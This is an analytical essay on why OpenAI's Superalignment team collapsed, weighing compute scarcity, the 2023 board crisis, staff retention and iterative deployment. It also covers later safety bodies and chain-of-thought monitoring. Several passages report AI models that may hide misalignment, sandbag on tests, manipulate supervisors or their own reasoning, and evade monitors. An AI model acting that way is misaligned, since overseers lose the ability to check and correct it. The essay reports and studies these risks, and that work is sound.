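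Critics' friends also shape what those critics find reasonable. Goldman reported that several leading researchers, including LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, thought the AI safety community exaggerated the danger and that AGI was decades away. On that view, OpenAI lost little when some overly worried staff left in 2024. Progress since then has made the forecast of decades much harder to defend, though it does not show that the departing staff were right about the danger.

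Brundage made the most careful statement about readiness, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that he saw whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

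That distinction separates him from Leike. Any company that learns as it goes will be unready for systems it has not built yet, so Brundage's statement could be true even if iterative deployment is working well. Leike claimed that OpenAI was not on the right trajectory, which would mean that continuing on the same course would not fix the problem. Brundage helped develop OpenAI's release policy and kept defending its history after he left, so he should not be counted as an opponent of releasing in steps.

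Brundage objected to limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) noted an earlier dispute over publishing at OpenAI, in which Altman criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

### The case against learning by release

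Most of these people criticised how OpenAI carried out its strategy. Saunders and Aschenbrenner also gave reasons to doubt that the strategy could work for the most dangerous systems.

Saunders told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2024 that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. He said the Apollo engineers carefully predicted and assessed risks, and had enough redundancy to adapt and bring the crew home when something went badly wrong on Apollo 13. The company behind the Titanic was competing to build bigger ships, and it put a lot of work into watertight compartments but did not provide enough lifeboats for everyone. Saunders said he had left because he did not want to end up working for the Titanic of AI.

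Apollo itself was gradual. NASA sent crews around the Earth, then around the Moon, and then to within a few miles of its surface before anyone landed. The comparison is therefore compatible with going gradually, but it supports working out what could go wrong at the next step, and how to survive it, before taking that step.

The Titanic's owners had also learned from an earlier release, the nearly identical Olympic, which had carried passengers since June 1911. That September, the Olympic collided with a warship and two of its compartments flooded, but it still reached port. Everyone noticed the accident, but it did not resemble the Titanic's, in which an iceberg opened more compartments than the design could cope with. The collision showed that the compartments worked against one kind of damage, and it may have made the ships seem safer than they were.

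Saunders's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 came closer to evidence than the lifeboat analogy, which cannot show that OpenAI lacked comparable safeguards. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This supports both Leike's complaint about security and Aschenbrenner's memo. If someone had stolen and published a model, OpenAI could have strengthened its controls for the next one but could not have got the first one back.

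Saunders also thought developers would not learn enough from releases. Like the Superalignment team's founders, he thought they would need new methods for systems that can manipulate their supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after release. The team was supposed to find those methods, and he found it terrifying to work them out along the way when a mistake could be catastrophic. He said that OpenAI would claim to be improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

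Aschenbrenner's objection was about speed. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, he argued that AI might match human AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Within that year, developers would go from systems they can supervise with RLHF to systems for which RLHF no longer works, with very little time to discover how their methods fail. He thought the stakes would rise just as quickly, so the first serious safety failure anyone notices might already be a catastrophe.

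Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a company takes three months to release a model, notice a fault, understand it and train a fix. With two years between generations, the company can complete eight such rounds before it has to rely on what it learned. With three months, it can complete only one, even if none of the releases is reckless.

Aschenbrenner largely accepted that automated AI researchers would speed up safety work too. He thought alignment was solvable and wanted companies to put these automated researchers to work on it, much as Leike had planned. He did not want the United States to stop building AI, and he thought a secure lead over its rivals would allow time for caution. But some parts of the process are hard to speed up. A customer may need months to discover that an AI agent has been making quiet errors in the accounts, and legislatures are slower still. People must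 also work out beforehand how to tell whether the automated researchers' fixes work.

Aschenbrenner's argument gives OpenAI little reason to change course unless progress is fast, in which case most of the useful learning has to happen before the fast period begins. OpenAI could not dismiss that possibility, because it had warned of it too, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

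Almost all of these statements were voluntary, and nobody cross-examined the people who made them. Campbell, however, testified under oath on 7 May 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission.

Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. When OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, it let the members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody there did such work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

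According to the same article, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team. Either she or the reporter was mistaken, because OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, as Axios reported at the time. The error makes two separate decisions, about six months apart, look like one.

Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power to develop commercial products, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer fits her own policy work better than it fits the work of the Superalignment team, whose plan needed so much compute that it depended on the money and machines that commercial success brought. OpenAI's lawyers had a reasonable point, but it does not explain how the company divided those machines once it had them.

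Campbell made two other concessions, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She said xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This undermines Musk as a champion of safety, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was prepared. She also said she had supported Altman's return after the board fired him in 2023, because she thought it was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

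Her testimony is credible partly because she had said much the same before there was any trial. In her 2024 resignation message, she told colleagues that she was leaving after Brundage's departure and the end of their team. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reproduced part of the message. But she did not work on the Superalignment team, so she was a better witness to the company's general direction than to how it treated that team.

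Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified for the company that in his experience it had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. That figure and Kokotajlo's count of 16 could both be right, because Kolter included people who build guardrails for current models and investigate misuse. He joined the board in August 2024, three months after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, so his experience does not cover the period that Leike complained about.

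On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and he would have missed the deadline even if everything Campbell said was true. They did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety. The judge had also kept much of the relevant argument out of the courtroom. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that she told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she barred discussion of existential threats from AI, which were the reason OpenAI had given for creating the Superalignment team.

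## What else could explain the team's collapse?

Several explanations for the Superalignment team's collapse don't depend on OpenAI's belief in iterative deployment. A company with millions of customers can run short of chips for research even if its leaders think it learns nothing about safety from those customers. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests another explanation, that OpenAI believed it could make AI safe by releasing models and learning from them, so it concentrated on releases and neglected problems that releases would not reveal. Blaming that belief requires showing that it led OpenAI's leaders to treat the team as they did.

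### The board crisis of November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever co-led the team and sat on OpenAI's six-member board. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the New Yorker investigation that gave the 1–2% figure, describes memos that Sutskever secretly sent to three other board members. He and some colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents. The memos alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board, and had deceived them about safety procedures. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

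Altman's allies campaigned for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again in less than five days. By then Sutskever had publicly regretted his part, but he still lost his board seat, as did Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI until May 2024. Samuel reported in Vox that nobody had seen him at the office for about six months and that he had been leading the team remotely.

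If this crisis destroyed the team, its position should have been sound until November and then worsened. Five of the six people who spoke to Kahn did say that the team's access to compute got worse after November. A team needs a senior advocate to get scarce chips, and this team's most senior advocate had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive. Leike kept his job, but he had never had a co-founder's standing.

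But the sixth source said the team was short of compute from the start, and the refusals do not look like simple revenge. Murati took part in them and reportedly told Leike that the pledge had never been realistic. She had given Sutskever material for his memos, and she told Farrow and Marantz that she stood by all of it. Because she shared Sutskever's doubts about Altman, she had no obvious reason to punish Sutskever's team, and she may well have refused because she thought there were too few chips.

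It is also unclear how much the crisis was about safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted to prevent dangerously rapid development and Altman wanted a profitable company. But Farrow and Marantz describe the memos as more about honesty than safety.

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned releases. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the New Yorker reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it from an employee. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the company's internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said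 no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

If these accounts are right, they count against OpenAI's conduct more than its philosophy. The routine OpenAI staff described in 2022 included a risk analysis before each launch. A company that skips the analysis has nothing to compare the results with, so it learns less from the release.

Distrust of Altman also predated the team. During negotiations with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter under which OpenAI might stop competing with another company that was close to AGI and help that company instead. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz, Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.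 Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. ChatGPT came out two years later, so its success cannot have caused that quarrel.

Altman has offered his own explanation for the departures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". He could mean that he rejects the argument about first tries, in which case the philosophy behind iterative deployment would help explain the departures after all. He could equally mean that he dislikes delays, or that he and the safety researchers did not get on. The remark is too vague to support any of these readings.

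Peter Salib, a law professor, thought the resignations made it harder to dismiss the board crisis as ordinary corporate politics. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he argued that because OpenAI had the best models and immense resources, researchers who believed AI was dangerous would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. Six days after he published this on 22 May, Leike joined Anthropic, where he could do similar research with other leading models. Sutskever would have had a strong reason to leave even if OpenAI had given his team every chip it asked for.

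### Scarce chips and commercial pressure

A chip shortage would squeeze long-term research at almost any AI company, whatever its theory of safety. If the shortage was the main cause, the team's trouble should have begun with ChatGPT's success rather than with the board crisis, and other research without a near-term product should have suffered too.

There is plenty of evidence for the shortage. On 15 May 2024, Fortune (2024) mentioned the 20% pledge alongside the "prohibitive" cost of developing leading models. That February, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Altman wanted to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture, which suggests he thought he needed more chips. Many employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike wrote to him urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved,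 according to the New Yorker passages in Mowshowitz. The search for chips therefore also caused some of the distrust.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described how a product uses up research capacity. He said much of a large AI company's compute goes to inference, running finished models for customers. The company also needs engineers and salespeople, and many of its researchers work on product features. It divides whatever is left among many projects.

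Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 to serve customers and 25 to build the next product, then splits the other 15 among ten research projects, so each gets 1.5. A company with 10 units and a single project can give that project all 10, more than six times as much.

Sutskever had a stake in this argument, because he was explaining why his own, much smaller company could compete. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending five or six billion dollars a year on experiments alone, while Sutskever's company had raised three billion in total. But Sutskever knew OpenAI from the inside, and what he described could leave a team with 1–2% of the compute even if nobody was hostile to its work.

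Commercial pressure and iterative deployment are hard to separate because the same launch can bring in both money and information. But a company can learn from deployment without selling widely, as OpenAI did when it gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to a few partners. That takes far fewer chips than serving everyone who will pay, so selling creates most of the demand for chips. Even a company that expected to learn nothing from its customers would need their money to buy chips.

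The philosophy of iterative deployment may still have made commercial pressure harder to resist. If releasing a model counts as safety work, an executive can give chips to a launch without feeling that he is taking them away from safety. This is plausible, but it would leave little evidence, since the executive would make the same decision for commercial reasons anyway.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other research that had no product yet. In September 2024, after a long period of research, it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody has published how many chips the reasoning researchers received. If they also struggled to get extra chips, scarcity would explain most of what happened to Leike's team. If they got what they asked for, OpenAI was able to wait for results but preferred research that it expected to sell.

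### A promise that kept people from leaving

The pledge may have been partly a way to keep staff. According to New Yorker extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in meetings in spring 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for a team inside OpenAI. Leike told the magazine that the result "was a pretty effective retention tool".

OpenAI had reason to prefer an internal team to a prize. The researchers who left in 2020 had built one of its main rivals, so the company knew that losing people who worried about safety could hurt it. An internal team with a huge budget gave researchers a reason to stay, whereas a prize would have paid for research anywhere.

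A company that mainly wanted this effect would announce an impressive number without a schedule anyone could hold it to. The pledge and Murati's reported remark about it are both consistent with this.

However, Leike was describing the pledge's effect, which doesn't establish why OpenAI made it. Salaries also keep people from leaving, but that doesn't mean employers never intended to pay them. Leike was speaking after he had fallen out with the company. OpenAI also gave grants to outside researchers, which did little to keep its own staff.

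Retention also fails to explain why OpenAI let the pledge lapse, because breaking a promise to researchers tends to drive them away. Perhaps its leaders thought the researchers would accept less than they had been promised. They may also have worried less about losing them after November 2023, when most of the company had threatened to leave in support of Altman. These are guesses, and no source reports anyone reasoning this way.

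What the collapse shows about iterative deployment depends on whether OpenAI's leaders meant to deliver the compute they promised. If they did, and later gave it to products, their faith in releases may have made that decision easier. If they never expected to deliver it, releases didn't displace a real plan, and the episode is mostly about a misleading promise.

### Folding the team into the rest of research

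OpenAI described the end of the team as a reorganisation that would integrate the remaining researchers into its wider research. Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought this might be an improvement. They thought having a separate team may have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

Moving safety researchers into product teams has some advantages. A researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about odd behaviour early and can try a new method on the real system. It may also be easier to get chips for an experiment within a project that already has them. OpenAI's work on RLHF grew a great deal after moving to the product teams, but it grew because customers wanted better answers. Work on models that do not exist yet has no customers, so a researcher who moves to a product team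 may have to drop it.

Holmes also gave reasons for doubt, including that the new structure seemed to put more power directly in Altman's hands.

A company that reorganises for good scientific reasons will normally decide who will continue each project before making the change. OpenAI dissolved the team as its leaders were resigning, and several other safety researchers soon left too. The reorganisation also cannot explain the shortage of compute, which came first.

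Salib considered a less flattering version, in which the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. He found this implausible because both men could easily have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on making AI more capable. His better argument is that OpenAI had said superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ten months is very little time to learn that a team working on the problem is unnecessary. This is a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger, but it does not apply if OpenAI still thought the work necessary and only wanted to organise it differently.

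TIME described Superalignment as the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams. The other two worked on models already in use and the models coming next, so OpenAI closed the team whose work was furthest from any release. A company that relied on its releases to reveal problems might have made the same choice. But the team's two leaders had also just left, which is a simpler explanation.

### Leike at Anthropic

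Anthropic also sells access to its models and releases them in steps. If this were enough to displace long-term alignment research, Leike should have had similar trouble after moving there.

He seems to have continued much of his old programme instead, since his work there in 2025 and 2026 included weak-to-strong training and a limited version of the automated alignment researcher.

So a company can release models in steps and also do this kind of research, but the comparison with Anthropic doesn't show that doing both is easy. The automated researchers' weak-to-strong experiment needed so little compute that a team with 1% of OpenAI's could have run it many times. It therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic would give such work a fifth of its compute, or protect a large allocation when its own products were short of chips.

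The work at Anthropic has also stayed fairly close to products, and researchers have tried some of the new methods on the company's commercial models. This gives some support to the experts who told Holmes that safety researchers should not work apart from everyone else. Anthropic may also find the research easy to support because some of it could improve its products.

Anthropic's leadership also differed from OpenAI's. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so at Anthropic Leike probably did not depend on a single senior ally who might lose a fight with the chief executive. This favours the political explanation of what happened at OpenAI. But two companies are too few to separate the effect of leadership from the effects of customer numbers, chip supply or the kind of research.

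Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, does not seem to think that releasing in steps will leave enough time by itself. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would stop a company from using a newly trained model to develop a more capable one for, at first, 60 to 90 days. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it this way. He thinks this would help people improve alignment step by step. Under his rule, a release would still use chips that safety researchers need, but it would also give them time.

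### Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever set up to do without products, is nearly the opposite case.

When Patel asked in November 2025 whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding the market "rat race", which forces companies to make difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because there was value in releasing powerful AI where people could see it.

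Patel then made the standard case for iterative deployment. He said planes became safer and the Linux operating system became more reliable mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he couldn't see why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, and the only question was what to release first.

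His reasons are rather different from OpenAI's, although he sounds like a convert to its philosophy. He was mainly concerned that future AI is hard to imagine. People can read an essay about a powerful system and forget it, but seeing the system work changes how they behave. He expected that as AI became visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety.

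Sutskever's argument mostly supports one of the purposes OpenAI gave for gradual release in 2023, which was to give society time to adjust. A government can decide to prepare after seeing a demonstration, even if developers can't learn from it whether the next model will deceive them.

He also said that deployment would involve a period of trial and error, by which he meant that the AI would learn its work on the job, as a bright and eager fifteen-year-old might learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The AI's learning would not necessarily teach the people in charge how to correct it, and a system that keeps learning after its release could drift from the version they tested.

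SSI also offers some evidence about compute. Sutskever told Patel that research needs some computing power but seldom the largest amount available. In 2012, researchers built AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition, with two graphics processors. The 2017 experiments behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, needed no more than 64. On 27 July 2026, SSI announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

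SSI's example makes a small first allocation, like the Superalignment team's 1–2%, look less damning. But SSI's researchers decide when to expand, while at OpenAI that decision belonged to people outside the team, who routinely refused its requests for more.

SSI has not entirely escaped commercial pressure either. In July it still had no product or revenue, and investors valued it at $32 billion. A month later Globes reported estimates that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. That is only a forecast, but even though SSI avoids customers, it still has to satisfy the investors who pay for its chips. SSI has also kept its work so private that outsiders cannot tell whether it produced better alignment research in two years without products than Leike did at Anthropic.

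### How much weight is left for the philosophy?

Most of these explanations are compatible because they apply to different stages. The wish to keep researchers may explain why OpenAI made such large promises with so little binding commitment. Scarce chips can account for a shortage in the team's first months, and Sutskever's defeat can explain why it got worse after November. Once both leaders had left, integrating the remaining researchers was the easiest option and possibly a good one.

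The more one of these explanations accounts for, the less is left for the others. If the team was short of compute from the start, the board crisis can only have made an existing problem worse. If OpenAI's leaders never expected to deliver the promised 20% of compute, the chip shortage matters less, because the team would have received far less than that even if chips had been plentiful. The evidence for the shortage and for the effects of the November board crisis is fairly strong. The evidence about what the leaders intended consists mainly of Leike's remark and Murati's, and both are consistent with a sincere but poorly thought-out promise.

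No published account describes an OpenAI executive refusing the team chips on the ground that releases would reveal the problem in time. Murati's reported reason was that the commitment was unrealistic. Altman and Brockman wrote in May 2024 that scalable oversight still needed a lot of foundational work, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that deployment alone would be enough.

The best evidence for some influence is indirect. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that alignment remained unsolved, but according to the New Yorker passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he now treated it as an inconvenience, like the algorithms that tempt people to keep scrolling on Instagram. People can notice, survive and correct that sort of failure, so a chief executive who pictures misalignment this way has less reason to protect a team that studies failures nobody will notice. But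 Altman published the essay a year after the team closed, and his views may have changed by then.

The philosophy of iterative deployment was therefore probably a minor cause that made it easier for OpenAI to postpone work it already had commercial reasons to postpone. The team would probably have ended in much the same way if OpenAI had had the same customers, chip shortage and board dispute but no theory about learning from release.

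## What did OpenAI put in the team's place?

None of the bodies OpenAI set up after May 2024 took over the Superalignment team's task. Some could hold back a finished model, and others advised on policy or promoted the company's mission. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company, and by 2026 OpenAI had tied it closely to a plan for an automated AI researcher.

| Body, rule or post | Dates | Function |
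|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | December 2023, revised April 2025 | Sets levels of danger at which OpenAI must add safeguards or stop |
| Safety and Security Committee | From May 2024 | Reviews safety practices; able to delay releases since September 2024 |
| AGI Readiness team | Closed October 2024 | Advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI |
| Mission Alignment team | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoted OpenAI's mission |
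| Head of preparedness | New appointment in February 2026 | Runs the work under the Preparedness Framework |

### When OpenAI must stop

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main set of rules for dangerous models, predates the Superalignment team's closure. In the first version, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. It then graded the model again with safeguards in place, and could release it only if all of these new grades were medium or lower. It could continue developing the model only if they were all high or lower.

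In April 2025 OpenAI cut the number of grades to two, High and Critical. It dropped persuasion as a category and made AI's ability to improve itself a separate one. A model with a High ability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

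The rules depend on OpenAI being able to measure what a model can do. A model hiding its misalignment would need to be able to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and to undermine safeguards. The 2025 version of the rules lists these abilities only as subjects for research and sets no level at which OpenAI must stop.

OpenAI applied the framework in August 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the result. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments but did not halt development altogether, perhaps because the evidence was preliminary or because it thought these environments were safe enough. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads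 that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%.

The rule slowed work on one model, and most of the chips moved to others. OpenAI doesn't indicate how much went to alignment. It suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use compute that falls under new controls, which is roughly what the 2023 pledge was about. Unlike the pledge, which would have moved chips to alignment, a rule like this one leaves open where they go.

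### Who can refuse a release

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after the Superalignment team closed. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) listed its directors as Altman, board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI disclosed at the same time that it was already training its next leading model. The committee could not block any model, including that one, and it was reviewing the decisions of one of its own members, Altman, who was OpenAI's chief executive.

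In September 2024 Altman left the safety committee, Kolter became its chair, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee gained the power to stop a release even if the release met the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential.

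This committee would be useful in the situation Leike feared in 2023, in which a few experts are still worried about a new system and every week of delay costs a fortune. Its members have no sales targets, so they can wait longer than a product manager can. But they would have the same inconclusive test results. Leike's proposed solution was to get better at measuring alignment in advance, and a committee of directors cannot do that research.

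The head of preparedness is closer to the science, since the job includes building tests of dangerous abilities, but it mostly concerns abilities that OpenAI expects in its next few models. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024 and appointed a new one in February 2026.

### Advice and mission

Despite their names, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment did not do the Superalignment team's research either. When OpenAI closed AGI Readiness in October 2024, it moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest of the staff across the company. It gave some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment.

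The purpose of the Mission Alignment team was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Altman named Joshua Achiam as its leader on 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced that she was leaving. When OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, it moved all seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Because Mission Alignment was not a technical alignment team, its closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's alignment research. Still, it meant that in less than two years OpenAI had closed three teams whose work did not depend on a product.

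### Alignment research after Leike

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gives the fullest account of what OpenAI's alignment researchers now do. He describes two ways of training a model to behave well. One is to have another AI judge the model's actions against written principles and reward it accordingly, which works well on average but can fail in situations that the training did not cover. The other is to give the model text that encourages good behaviour, or to draw out the good behaviour in text it has already been trained on. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

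Since both methods can fail, Pachocki thinks that checking a model's alignment is arguably even more important than improving it. Leike had told Wiblin much the same in 2023. OpenAI's main hope for checking alignment is chain-of-thought monitoring. Modern models reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI rewards them for good results while trying not to reward or punish the reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, and a monitor can look for one there. This is also why OpenAI hid the reasoning from customers when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. If everyone could have read the reasoning, OpenAI would presumably have come under pressure to train the model to make it look nice.

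OpenAI's evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by giving monitors access to the activity inside the network, but he still expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

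He argues that alignment should stay close to general research because the two have advanced together. RLHF was essential to the early assistants, and nobody could have monitored chains of thought before models produced them. OpenAI saw its first encouraging results with such models in mid-2023, just as the Superalignment team was starting, so a team working apart from that project could have missed the most useful monitoring tool of the next three years. This is a good argument against isolation. But working on the latest model seems to have produced tools suited to that model, since both of his examples become less effective as models improve. RLHF fails when people can no longer judge the answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring is already becoming less effective.

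It is hard to tell how big this programme is. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff covers much more than alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. It sorts the AI's work into phases such as designing, building and analysing, but doesn't separate alignment from other work. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* gives some idea of what the programme studies. One recent project, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth checking in safety evaluations. That should make existing checks more efficient, but it is some way from finding out how to supervise a superintelligence.

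Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared standards. His view is similar to what Leike wrote when he left OpenAI.

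### A new date for the automated researcher

OpenAI's original deadline for solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment falls in July 2027. Leike had hoped to mostly finish the automated alignment researcher a year earlier. In October 2025, Pachocki set different targets, The Information reported at the time. He aimed for an AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028.

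OpenAI says it has met the first target. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The second target is about 20 months later than Leike's date for a similar system and eight months later than OpenAI had hoped to solve the whole problem. Leike had said a delay would matter less if AI in general progressed slowly. But Pachocki thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the last ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development.

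In 2023, Leike wanted a system for alignment research. OpenAI now wants one for AI research in general, and points out that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is probably true, but the same system could also be used to make models more capable. Somebody will have to decide how much to use it for each, much as OpenAI's executives once divided chips between Leike's team and the products. The 2023 plan at least included a share of compute for alignment. Neither *An Alien Mind* nor *Research acceleration* sets such a share or gives a new date for solving the alignment problem.

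Altman and Pachocki gave a softer version of the target in a 2026 post quoted by The Decoder. They wrote that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff, and that automating everything would be dangerous. That worry is sensible, but it limits what the plan can deliver. Leike hoped for a hundredfold gain in research, which depended on automating at least 99% of the tasks. If AI does half of the tasks and people do the rest, the staff can do at most twice as much. Doubling alignment research would be welcome, but it would not keep up with AI improving at the speed Pachocki describes.

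In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it could not assume safety would keep pace. It promised to slow down or stop if it found that it could not safeguard a system well enough.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, which gave him a close view of how the company judges finished models. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the problem was the sprint from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care, rather than a missing rule. He called the culture at OpenAI "broken" in an interview with NPR (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead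 David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He did not blame his colleagues, who he said "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

Like Leike before him, Robinson complained about safety culture, but he also criticised iterative deployment by name. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he described OpenAI as looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable.

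OpenAI could accept that learning from failures means letting some happen. The main objection to iterative deployment is that the failures grow in scale. If each generation of models fails more harmfully than the last, people may eventually face a failure that they don't survive, or that leaves them with too little control to correct it.

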